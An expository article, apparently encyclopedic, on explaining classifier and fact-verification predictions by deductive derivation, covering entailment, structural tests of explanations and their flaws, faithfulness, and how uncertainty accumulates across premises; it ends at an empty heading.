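# Explaining a model's prediction by deductive derivation

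## What a deductive explanation is

A deductive explanation of a model's prediction is a sequence of statements that ends in the prediction. Each statement is either a starting point or follows from earlier statements. The model can be any classifier, which is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. That label is the prediction, whether or not it concerns the future. For example, a bank's model makes a prediction when it outputs "refuse" for a loan application.

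*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes the usual two stages of fact verification. A retriever finds the documents in a large collection that are most relevant to a claim, and a verifier then uses them to classify the claim as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) published 185,445 claims with verdicts of this kind. Annotators wrote the claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. One claim is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." Its verdict is "supported" because a sentence on one Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County and a sentence on another gives that county as the country's most populous. Both sentences are needed, which is unusual, since only 16.82% of the claims in FEVER need evidence from more than one sentence.

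The verdict is "not enough information" when the evidence is silent on a claim, which is easy to mistake for refutation. The verification prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) allows "refuted" only where the evidence contains a positive statement that is logically incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 against a claimed 1850. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), which takes its verdicts from FEVER, also assigns "not enough evidence" to any claim with a part that is neither supported nor refuted. Some datasets add a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence", which a rule in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) requires whenever the system has judged some passages to support the claim and others to refute it.

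### Propositions, premises and entailment

A proposition is a statement that is true or false, such as "Los Angeles County is the most populous county in the USA". A premise is a proposition that a step of a derivation uses to reach its conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever all the premises are true. The two Wikipedia sentences entail the claim about the riots because if the riots took place in Los Angeles County, and that county is the most populous, then they took place in the most populous county.

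A derivation is valid if the premises of each step entail that step's conclusion. It is sound if it is valid and its starting premises are all true. If we replace Los Angeles County with Cook County in both sentences, the derivation is still valid and its conclusion is still true, but both premises are false. So a valid derivation with a true conclusion is not necessarily sound.

Ordinary text seldom meets the standard of entailment, and language researchers mostly work with a looser relation, textual entailment, which holds when a competent reader would infer one text from another. The annotators of FEVER had to ask whether the chosen sentences alone gave them "strong reason to believe" the claim. The answer can depend on what a reader may add. Thorne and colleagues advised against marking "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted by a sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer, because a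 person can hold two citizenships. Yet they count "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" as refuted by a sentence that describes Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island. Both refutations need a premise that the evidence does not contain. The Kauai refutation needs the true premise that no Hawaiian island belongs to Fiji, while the Shakira refutation would need the false premise that no Colombian is Canadian. Anyone who writes out the full derivation has to state the missing premise, and a reader can then check it.

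A derivation for the verdict "supported" ends in the claim, and one for "refuted" ends in the claim's negation. "Not enough information" means that neither follows from the evidence. An explanation of that verdict therefore has to be about the evidence and what it lacks, because facts about the claim's subject, such as riots or islands, cannot establish it.

### Kotonya and Toni's definition

Kotonya and Toni (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification*, gave the term "deductive explanation" a formal definition. It is a pair $\langle P, R \rangle$, where $P$ is a finite, non-empty sequence of propositions and $R$ is a binary relation over them, that is, a set of ordered pairs. The pair explains a model's prediction on a given input if it includes some elements of that input and the prediction itself. In their example the claim concerns daffodils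 and the verdict is "verified". Slightly reworded, the propositions are:

- $p_1$: Plants of the narcissus genus, commonly known as daffodils, are perennial.
- $p_2$: The minimum life span of a perennial plant is two years.
- $p_3$: A daffodil plant can live for more than two years.

The relation is $R = \{(p_1, p_2), (p_2, p_3)\}$. The last proposition, $p_3$, is the claim. Strictly, the prediction is that $p_3$ deserves the label "verified", but Kotonya and Toni let the prediction stay implicit.

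Read as a chain of deductions, the example does not quite work. The pair $(p_1, p_2)$ would mean that a fact about all perennials follows from a fact about daffodils, and it does not; the two propositions merely share the word "perennial". The claim $p_3$ rests on $p_1$ and $p_2$ jointly. There is also a small gap at the end. If every daffodil died at exactly two years, $p_1$ and $p_2$ would both be true and $p_3$ false. Most readers would still infer $p_3$, so textual entailment holds where entailment fails. A derivation that closes the gap is longer:

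1. Daffodils are plants of the narcissus genus. (premise)
2. Plants of the narcissus genus are perennial. (premise)
3. Daffodils are perennial. (from 1 and 2)
4. The minimum life span of a perennial plant is two years. (premise)
5. Daffodils have a minimum life span of two years. (from 3 and 4)
6. No plant's minimum life span is also its maximum. (premise)
7. A daffodil plant can live for more than two years. (from 5 and 6)

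Kotonya and Toni deliberately leave $R$ open, so none of this is an error on their part. They suggest that it could stand for support, relevance, one proposition being a reason for another, or two propositions having something in common, and they also mention the chronological order of the evidence. This generality lets them count a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, as deductive. But it also means that calling an explanation "deductive" says little about it, since three sentences in order of publication would qualify.

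From here on, a deductive explanation is, more narrowly, a derivation offered to explain a particular prediction, with that prediction as its conclusion. A derivation is a sequence or tree of propositions in which each one, except the starting premises, follows from earlier ones by entailment or at least by textual entailment. It is a tree when a step has several premises, each with its own derivation. A chain of thought counts only if its steps meet this condition. Even then, a derivation can have structural faults, such as premises that contribute nothing.

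### Highlights, free text and arguments

A deductive derivation is a kind of structured explanation, as opposed to highlights or free text. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) uses these three categories in its review of 65 datasets of explanations collected from people.

A highlight explanation gives each word of the input a score for its importance to the prediction. Sun (2026) suggests in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that the top words for the claim about the riots could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Some methods score pairs of phrases instead, and might pair "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County". Such a pair is close to a premise, but it is neither true nor false until the reader connects the two phrases with "is".

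Free text consists of propositions with no explicit links between them. Kotonya and Toni, who call this format free-form, take an example from the fact-checking site Snopes, which rated a Facebook post about Alan Turing "mostly true". Snopes wrote that the post got most of its facts right, that no evidence connects Turing with the design of Apple's logo, and that his death in 1954 deserves closer examination than the post gave it. A reader can guess that the logo claim lowered the rating, but can't tell whether the remark about Turing's death also did.

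At the other end of the scale, Kotonya and Toni define argumentative explanations as whole arguments, each with premises and a conclusion, joined by relations of support and attack. Their example is the claim that the King of the United States lives in the White House, with the verdict "refuted". The first argument is that the country is a republic and has no king. The second is that the White House is the President's official residence and so cannot be a king's. These two support each other because they reach the same conclusion. A third argument, that the head of state is the President because republics typically use that title, supports the second by backing its premise. An argument attacks another either by undercutting it, when its conclusion contradicts one of the other's premises, or by rebutting it, when the two conclusions contradict each other. Evidence that the President's official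 residence was elsewhere would undercut the second argument without affecting the first.

Kotonya and Toni want explanations to include attacks when the model found conflicting evidence or gave its verdict with low confidence. A derivation can include only what leads to the verdict, so it omits anything that counts against it. This does no harm in the Los Angeles riots example, but it can mislead readers when the evidence is divided.

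### Explanation as deduction from laws

The idea that explaining something means deducing it is much older than machine learning. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) begin by explaining why the column in a mercury thermometer first drops and then rises when the thermometer is plunged into hot water. Their explanation combines particular conditions (a glass tube, partly filled with mercury, in hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The glass warms first and widens, so the mercury drops. The mercury then warms and expands more than the glass, so it rises. The conditions and laws together entail both changes. Hempel and Oppenheim required that the description of the event follow logically from the premises, that the deduction need at least one general law, that the premises be testable by experiment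 or observation, and that they be true. On this account, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the argument comes after the event or before it.

The requirements turned out to be too weak. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and the deduction explains the shadow's length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the same angle and the same law. This deduction is just as valid, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of the height. *Two Flagpoles are More Paradoxical than One* credits the objection to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* pairs it with Wesley Salmon's example of John Jones, a man who takes birth control pills.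 No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so Jones does not become pregnant. The argument is sound, but it does not explain why he does not become pregnant. Salmon concluded that an explanation must cite causes, and the shadow does not cause the pole's height, nor do the pills cause Jones not to become pregnant. van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, answered with a story about a man who built a tower exactly high enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace at sunset, so that the shadow does help to explain the height. But in the story, the man's wish for the shadow comes before the tower and causes him to build it, so the explanation still depends on a cause.

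### Justifying a verdict and reporting how the model reached it

The daffodil derivation reaches a conclusion about daffodils. A deduction in the style of Hempel and Oppenheim would instead have to conclude that a certain program, run on a certain input, output "verified", and its premises would be the input and the workings of the program. Someone who asks "why this verdict?" may want either one. *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016) illustrates the distinction with a bird classifier. "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes" justifies the label by what is in the picture, whereas "because filter 2 has a high activation" reports something that happened inside the network. The paper pursued justifications because they may be more useful to people without expert knowledge of computer vision. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) finds the same distinction in XPLAIN, a system that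 Swartout described in 1983, and warns that a justification can serve to persuade the user.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model does, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. They also conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

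Faithfulness comes in two forms, and an explanation can have one without the other. An explanation has functional faithfulness if it is true of the model's outputs over a stated set of inputs. It has process faithfulness if its steps correspond to intermediate states of the model that cause the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, while their explanatory faithfulness requires that the intermediate values given by the explanation closely match the activations in the model's layers. Process faithfulness also requires that the matched states cause the output, because a network may compute a quantity and then not use it.

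Suppose a crude fact-checker outputs "supported" whenever most of a claim's words occur in the evidence. It gives the right verdict on the claim about the riots, and someone attaches the derivation through Los Angeles County as the explanation. The derivation is sound and plausible. It even yields a functionally faithful statement, that any evidence including the two Wikipedia sentences gets the verdict "supported" on this claim. But it is false as an account of the process, because the program never combined two facts about a county. If someone inserts "did not" into the claim, nearly all the words still match, so the program outputs "supported" again, where a reader who trusted the derivation would have expected "refuted".

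The process is harder to read off in a real neural network, and the definition of faithfulness does not settle how to measure it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compared three established measures for highlights. The first tests whether the scores predict how the output changes when the input changes, the second whether the highlighted words alone preserve the prediction, and the third whether removing those words weakens it. They proved that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, "accurately reflects the model" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims about the model and which comparisons would test that claim. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree,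 since any explanation simpler than the model will deviate from it somewhere.

Validity does not show process faithfulness either. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's warning against confusing a faithful explanation with correct argumentation for the task, which has nothing to do with how the model decides. If a model reached its verdict by a bad inference, a faithful account of the process must include that inference, so it cannot be a valid derivation. Repairing the inference would make the derivation valid but hide the mistake from anyone looking for it.

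## Tests of a derivation's structure

Some faults in a derivation are visible in its structure, such as a premise that is never used or a conclusion that supports itself. Kotonya and Toni defined five properties that exclude such faults and gave formulas for scoring four of them. They treat a deductive explanation $\langle P, R \rangle$ as a graph in which the propositions in $P$, including the prediction $\hat{y}$, are nodes and each pair $(p, q)$ in $R$ is an arrow from $p$ to $q$.

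- Coherence: no subset of $P$ is contradictory.
- Non-circularity: no chain of arrows leads from a proposition back to itself.
- Strong relevance: $(p, \hat{y}) \in R$ for every $p$ in $P$.
- Weak relevance: for every $p$ in $P$, a chain of arrows leads from $p$ to $\hat{y}$.
- Non-redundancy: if we delete any $p$ other than $\hat{y}$, along with its arrows, the remainder is no longer a deductive explanation of the prediction.

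The premises of a coherent derivation contain no contradiction, either between two premises or among several. For example, "daffodils are perennial", "every perennial lives for at least two years" and "no daffodil lives for two years" contradict one another only when all three are taken together. Coherence matters because contradictory premises entail every statement, so a derivation from them is valid whatever its conclusion.

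For an explanation with $N$ propositions, the scores for relevance and redundancy are:

$$\mathrm{Rel}_{\text{weak}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p \in P} [\text{a chain leads from } p \text{ to } \hat{y}]$$

$$\mathrm{Rel}_{\text{strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p \in P} [(p, \hat{y}) \in R]$$

$$\mathrm{Red} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p \in P} [p \in X]\,[p \in G_R]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. $X$ is the model's input, and $G_R$ is the graph, which should form a single connected piece. The best redundancy score is 0, and Kotonya and Toni take any higher score as a sign that at least one proposition is redundant.

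In their daffodil example, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are evidence, $p_3$ is the claim, and the arrows run from $p_1$ to $p_2$ and from $p_2$ to $p_3$. If $p_3$ is the prediction, strong relevance is 1/3, because only $p_2$ has an arrow to it. Weak relevance is 1 if $p_3$ counts as connected to itself by a chain with no arrows, and 2/3 otherwise. The redundancy score is 0 if the conclusion counts as part of the input, which is the natural reading because a fact-checker receives the claim along with the evidence. If only the evidence counts, the score is 1/3, and the proposition counted as redundant is the conclusion itself.

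### Problems with the definitions as written

Strong relevance is incompatible with non-circularity. It requires an arrow to $\hat{y}$ from every proposition in $P$, including $\hat{y}$ itself, and an arrow from $\hat{y}$ to itself is a circle. Weak relevance has a similar but milder problem, because it requires a chain from $\hat{y}$ to itself. Such a chain can avoid being a circle only if a single proposition with no arrows counts as a chain. But if such a chain also counts in the definition of non-circularity, every proposition leads back to itself and every explanation is circular.

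Strong relevance also fails whenever a premise leads to the conclusion only through an intermediate step, as $p_1$ does. In the seven-proposition version of the daffodil derivation, which closes the gap in the original, only propositions 5 and 6 lead directly to the conclusion, so the score is 2/7.

Non-redundancy is even harder to satisfy. Under Kotonya and Toni's general definition, an explanation only has to include the prediction and some element of the input. The test never deletes the prediction, so the remainder stops being an explanation only if it has no input element left. If an explanation $P$ contains two or more propositions besides the prediction, we can keep one that comes from the input and delete another, and the remainder is still an explanation. Every such explanation is therefore redundant, including the daffodil example, even though that example's redundancy score can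 be 0. If the claim counts as input, even an explanation with one premise is redundant, because the claim alone supplies both the prediction and an input element.

The redundancy score has a different fault. It rises with every proposition that is not in the input, and intermediate conclusions usually aren't. Suppose the input contains the claim and propositions 1, 2 and 4 of the longer daffodil derivation. Propositions 3 and 5 are intermediate conclusions, and proposition 6 is the background premise that closes the gap. Because these three of the seven propositions are not in the input, the score rises to 3/7, and the complete derivation scores worse than the incomplete one.

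The coherence score does not measure coherence either:

$$\mathrm{Coh} = \frac{1}{N'}\sum_{P' \subseteq P} [P' \text{ does not contradict } \hat{y}]\,[P' \text{ does not contradict } X]$$

Here $N'$ is the number of subsets of $P$. The formula compares each subset with the prediction and the input, whereas the definition concerns contradictions within $P$. As a result, the formula mis-scores refutations. Suppose the claim is that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. The premises are that Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian island and that no Hawaiian island belongs to Fiji, and the conclusion is that Fiji's largest island is not Kauai. These three propositions are consistent with each other. But if the input consists of the claim and the first premise, every subset contradicts it except the empty set and the set containing only the first premise. Six of the eight subsets therefore count as contradictions,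 and the refutation scores 1/4 even though it is coherent.

### Repairs

Both relevance tests work if they exclude the prediction itself. Strong relevance then requires an arrow to $\hat{y}$ from every other proposition, weak relevance requires a chain of at least one arrow, and both scores have a denominator of $N - 1$. Non-circularity should likewise consider only chains of at least one arrow. The original daffodil example now scores 1 for weak relevance and 1/2 for strong relevance, and the seven-proposition version scores 1 and 1/3. A full score for strong relevance no longer requires a circle. A low score means only that many propositions are used only before the last step, which is not a fault in the derivation.

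A test for circularity has to merge equivalent propositions before checking for cycles. *Graph of Verification* (2025) explains that cycles are excluded because no statement's validity should depend on itself. But *DAG-Math* (2025) points out that a cycle is impossible if each occurrence of a formula is a separate node and arrows run only from earlier lines to later ones. A derivation could then use its conclusion, slightly reworded, as a premise and still pass the test.

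*DAG-Math* also covers proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of the conclusion, derives a contradiction, and then discards the assumption. Such a proof has no cycle, but it fails the coherence test because it contains both the assumption and its denial. The test should therefore apply only to the starting premises.

The natural repair for non-redundancy is to define it by entailment. A derivation is non-redundant if its starting premises entail the conclusion but would not if we removed any one of them. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, apply the same idea to each step of a mathematical solution. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify the step, but would not be enough if we removed any of them.

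The whole derivation needs testing as well as each step, because a premise that one step needs may be redundant overall. Suppose someone derives from the two premises about Los Angeles County that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, and then concludes that the riots took place in a county. Each step needs all its premises, but the final conclusion follows from the riots' location alone, so the premise about population is redundant.

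The seven-proposition daffodil derivation passes both versions of the test, since each of its four starting premises is necessary. The three-proposition original fails if strict entailment is required, because it doesn't strictly entail the claim even with all its premises in place. If textual entailment is enough, the result depends on the reader. Someone who already knows what "perennial" means can infer the claim without $p_2$, so $p_2$ is redundant for that reader.

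The remaining limitation is that $R$ contains only pairs, so two arrows to the same conclusion can mean either that it needs both premises together or that each is enough by itself. Removing one premise destroys the derivation only if both are needed. Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, proposes a record for each inference that lists its joint premises and its conclusion, with separate records for alternative proofs. Park also defines a derivation's depth as the number of arrows in the longest chain to its conclusion, and its bulk as the number of distinct arrows that lead there directly or indirectly. The original daffodil example has depth 2 and bulk 2, and the longer version has depth 3 and bulk 6. Writing the same argument in finer steps can change these numbers, so Park insists on fixing the level of detail before comparing derivations.

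### An invalid derivation that passes

Consider another explanation for the daffodil claim:

1. Daffodils grow from bulbs. (premise)
2. Some plants that grow from bulbs can live for more than two years. (premise)
3. A daffodil plant can live for more than two years. (from 1 and 2)

All three propositions are true, so they are coherent. Arrows run from both premises to the conclusion and nowhere else, which makes the explanation non-circular and both strongly and weakly relevant. But the inference is a fallacy, because the premises would still be true if daffodils were among the bulb plants that die within two years. Only the test that uses entailment detects the fallacy.

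The table compares the three daffodil explanations, counting the claim and the retrieved evidence as input.

| Test | Three propositions | Seven propositions | Bulb fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong relevance, original | 1/3 | 2/7 | 2/3 |
| Redundancy, original (0 is best) | 0 | 3/7 | 0 |
| Weak relevance, repaired | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong relevance, repaired | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Non-redundancy by loss of entailment | fails | passes | fails |

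The fallacy does better than the only valid derivation on three of the four numerical scores and ties on the other, because the graph tests can detect a proposition with no arrow but not an unjustified arrow. The last test requires that the full set of premises entail the conclusion. Without this requirement, every derivation whose premises don't entail its conclusion would pass, because the conclusion still wouldn't follow after a premise was deleted.

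Explanations written by people often have this defect. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, translated samples from three datasets into first-order logic and checked whether each explanation entailed its answer. On average, 20% of the explanations were valid with no redundant premises, 22% were valid but had redundant premises, and 58% were invalid, though most of the sample would have passed as coherent prose. The largest group of invalid explanations, 26% of the total, lacked a plausible premise. One was for a question about which trait of bean plants is unaffected by changes in the environment. The explanation was that seed type is inherited and that the environment affects acquired characteristics. To reach the answer, a reader must take the second claim to mean that the environment affects only acquired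 characteristics, and must add that anything affected by a change in the environment is affected by the environment. The percentages are rough, since the two annotators agreed on only 72% of the explanations they both labelled.

### Reference derivations and later scores

Kotonya and Toni published code for their scores but no experiments, so there is no evidence on whether the scores agree with people's judgements or distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Fact-checking benchmarks are little help in testing this. In *SoK*, a September 2026 survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues found no reference derivations in any of the seven standard benchmarks they considered, including FEVER. A system that derives its verdict from the evidence therefore gets the same score as one that merely predicts the same label. Kekatos and colleagues suggest adding a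 score for the validity of derivations to OpenFactCheck, an evaluation tool whose leaderboard currently reports accuracy, speed and cost.

One of the seven, *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), comes closer to a derivation than a bare label does. Its 4,568 real-world claims have written justifications of how the evidence leads to the verdict, but these are free text with no marked steps.

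Outside that group, *CHECKWHY* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) provides a tree of reasoning for each of 13,062 supported or refuted causal claims. For example, the reasoning for the claim that military crises reduced the silver content of Roman coins runs through a financial crisis and an increase in the amount of currency. GPT-4 drafted the trees and people corrected them. However, few of the steps are clearly deductive. In a sample of 50 instances, 36% of the steps went from a cause to its effect, and 14.5% were inductive generalisations, which can have true premises and a false conclusion. The trees also do not distinguish joint premises from independent ones, because Si and colleagues found the difference too hard to tell. The trees are therefore useful for testing relevance, but not as a standard of validity.

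Most later work on scoring structure concerns mathematical and general reasoning by language models. *PRMBench* (2025) contains 6,216 samples with 83,456 labels on individual steps, and its categories include non-redundancy and non-circular logic. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) also reports results in both categories. These scores measure how well a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution, detects redundancy and circular logic, so they do not directly grade an explanation.

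Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether language models can identify each step's premises. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises, and 86% of those it listed were correct. It did better when asked for all of a step's premises at once than when asked about each earlier step separately, as one would expect if premises often support a step only in combination. Checking each step against only its premises, instead of all the preceding text, improved error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points.

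*CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured redundancy in the chains of thought of 21 models on 896 problems. It divided each chain into steps, built a graph of them, and searched for the shortest path whose steps alone were enough to derive the correct answer, with GPT-5 as the judge. The redundancy ratio, which is the share of steps outside this path, averaged 0.33 for Gemini-3-Pro and 0.78 for DeepSeek-R1, which wrote about 150 steps per problem when about 12 were enough. This measure is close to redundancy by loss of entailment, but it relies on a language model's judgement of what follows.

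A step that is redundant in the derivation may still have affected the output. If a model checks its first answer, finds a mistake and corrects it, the shortest path through the derivation can leave out both the mistake and the check. Removing them improves the derivation but makes it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

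## When one proposition follows from others

The bulb fallacy passes every structural test except the one that uses entailment, so it matters a great deal what counts as one proposition following from others. There are at least three standards, and a step can meet one and fail another.

### Three standards for a step

The strictest standard is entailment in a formal logic. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall" because no change in the meaning of "Tom", "tall" or "thin" could make the first true and the second false. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) contrasts this example with the step from "Tom is thin" to "Tom is not overweight". The conclusion of that step must also be true if the premise is, but only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. A program that treats the two words as arbitrary symbols will reject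 the step until someone adds the premise that no thin person is overweight.

Textual entailment depends on the reader. In the most widely cited definition (Dagan and colleagues, 2009), a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most probably true. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) criticized two parts of this definition. First, readers don't draw every inference they are entitled to. Someone who reads that Charles is enjoying a relaxing bath could conclude that he does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing, but few people would think of it. Second, "most probably" allows guesses. If John entered a million-ticket raffle, he most probably lost, but a reader isn't justified in concluding that he lost, because somebody wins. Korman and colleagues therefore require that a reader would typically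 be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself.

The third standard is probable support, where the premises make the conclusion likely but not certain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), someone has seen a thousand white swans and concludes that all swans are white.

The inference from "There are Algerians in Paris" to "There are Algerians in France" fails the first standard, since nothing in the form of the two sentences connects Paris with France. Fixing the meanings of the words does not guarantee the conclusion either, because Paris could come to belong to another country. The inference is still a textual entailment, because readers typically know that Paris is in France, and for the same reason the premise makes the conclusion almost certain. The table compares this inference with three others.

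| Inference | Formal entailment | Textual entailment | Probable support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom is tall and thin, so Tom is tall | yes | yes | yes |
| There are Algerians in Paris, so there are Algerians in France | no | yes | yes |
| John entered a million-ticket raffle, so John lost | no | no | yes |
| Some axioms, so a theorem that takes 100 steps to prove | yes | no | yes |

The last row shows that textual entailment is not just a weaker version of formal entailment. The axioms guarantee the theorem, but an ordinary reader who sees only the axioms is not justified in inferring it.

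### Unstated premises

The inference about the Algerians becomes valid if we add the premise that Paris is in France and take the meaning of "in" for granted. Formal entailment needs another premise, that anyone in a place is also in any place that contains it.

Other gaps are harder to close. An early dataset of textual entailments includes the step from a sentence describing Yemen as an Arab state to "The national language of Yemen is Arabic". If the missing premise is that Arab states typically have Arabic as their national language, the conclusion is still only probable. Deleting "typically" makes the step valid, but a single exception would then refute the premise. The uncertainty is now in the premise instead of the step, and a reader can at least look for an exception.

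Adding a premise can make any step valid without improving it. In the bulb fallacy, the conclusion about daffodils rested on the fact that some bulb plants can live for more than two years. Suppose we add a third premise, that if the first two are true, then so is the conclusion. The derivation is now valid. It is also sound, because in standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its second half is true, and daffodils do live that long. None of the three premises is redundant. The derivation now passes the entailment test as well as the structural ones, but it gives no better reason for its conclusion than before.

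Nobody could establish the added premise without first finding out how long daffodils live. The premise that every plant grown from a bulb can live for more than two years would also make the step valid, but a botanist could test it on tulips and onions. An added premise strengthens a derivation only if there is evidence for it that does not depend on the conclusion.

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) builds this requirement into a program that checks numerical answers about company accounts. Suppose a language model gives Apple's total operating expenses for 2025 as $283,111 million, which is the sum of the cost of goods sold, research and development, and selling and administration. If the model could also supply the premise that operating expenses are the sum of these three items, its answer would follow. VeriFin instead takes the formula from the question, the calculations declared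 in the company's filing, a list of standard definitions, or a definition in the filing's text. The correct formula leaves out the cost of goods sold and gives 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151, so the program rejects the answer. If it can't determine the formula from any of these sources, it abstains.

### Why a rule of inference cannot be one more premise

The premise added to the bulb fallacy has the same form as the one in Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue from 1895. It concerns a step from Euclid:

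- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not the conditional C, "if A and B are true, Z must be true", and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z. It agrees to accept C when Achilles asks, but points out that someone could accept A, B and C and still reject Z if they failed to see the truth of D, "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true". It accepts D too, and then asks for a further conditional, E. Some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps, with several million to come. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the dialogue drew no response in Carroll's lifetime but is now a classic of the philosophy of logic.

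Achilles mistakenly treats a rule of inference as a premise. A premise is a proposition in the notebook, whereas a rule lets us write down a new proposition once certain others are there. For example, modus ponens lets us write "Q" after "P" and "if P, then Q". However many conditionals Achilles collects, he can reach Z only by applying a rule to them. C is also unnecessary, since Z already follows from A and B. In the bulb fallacy, by contrast, the conclusion does not follow from the original premises unless we add the corresponding conditional.

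A derivation must therefore end in steps that its reader can take without further argument. Cutting a step into smaller ones helps if they are easier to recognise as valid, but eventually only another of the Tortoise's conditionals is left to add. If the reader is a program with fixed rules, a step is small enough when the program can check it. For people, there is no fixed size. Korman and colleagues define textual entailment relative to a group of readers, so that "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" for chemists but not for people who don't know that both names refer to the same compound.

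Formal entailment is transitive, so if each line of a proof entails the next, the first line entails the last. The size of the steps therefore matters less than it does for textual entailment, which is not transitive. In the 100-step proof, each line may textually entail the next even though the axioms do not textually entail the theorem. Leaving out intermediate steps keeps such a derivation valid but can make it useless as an explanation.

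### How doubt accumulates

Entailment guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true, and premises drawn from retrieved documents are seldom certain. Let the uncertainty $u$ of a proposition be 1 minus its probability. If premises $A_1, \dots, A_n$ entail a conclusion $C$, then

$$u(C) \le u(A_1) + u(A_2) + \dots + u(A_n).$$

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, uses two broken matches to explain how the probabilities of premises limit the probability of a conclusion. The matches are 0.9 and 0.8 long and lie lengthwise in a box of length 1. Their lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises. However we arrange the matches, they overlap by at least 0.7, so the probability that both premises are true is at least 0.7. A conclusion that follows from them is at least that probable.

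If a step is invalid, probable premises don't guarantee any minimum probability for the conclusion. Suppose Mary has a 90% chance of beating John, and John has an 80% chance of beating Sue. If they are competing for the highest mark in a test, Mary must have at least a 70% chance of beating Sue. But in a tennis tournament where everyone plays everyone, Mary can beat John and lose to Sue even if John beats Sue, so her chance of beating Sue could be anything.

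If each of the four starting premises of the longer daffodil derivation is 95% probable, the conclusion is at least 80% probable. With twenty such premises, the guaranteed minimum is zero. An extreme case is a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. The premise that a particular ticket will lose is almost certain, but the million such premises, one for each ticket, together entail that no ticket will win, which is false.

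Removing redundant premises is useful because it can lower the limit on a conclusion's uncertainty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four premises have uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, so the conclusion's uncertainty can be at most their sum, 9/11. But the conclusion follows without the fourth premise, and dropping it lowers the limit to 5/11.

Multiplying the probabilities of two premises, instead of adding their uncertainties, is correct only if the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one makes the other neither more nor less likely. Two premises from the same unreliable web page are not independent. For the two matches, multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, but the real overlap can be anything from 0.7 to 0.8.

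The same problem arises with doubtful steps. If 5% of the steps in 100 ten-step derivations are wrong, there are 50 wrong steps. The number of derivations without errors could be anywhere from 50, if each error is in a different derivation, to 95, if five derivations contain all the errors. Multiplying gives $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, or about 60 derivations, but this assumes that errors occur independently. Often they don't, because someone who misreads a term in one step is likely to misread it in the next. Multiplication works without independence if each factor is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are, but assessing each step separately does not give that probability. The product is also not the probability that the conclusion is true, because a derivation that contains an error can still have a true conclusion.

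### Human-written steps checked against their premises

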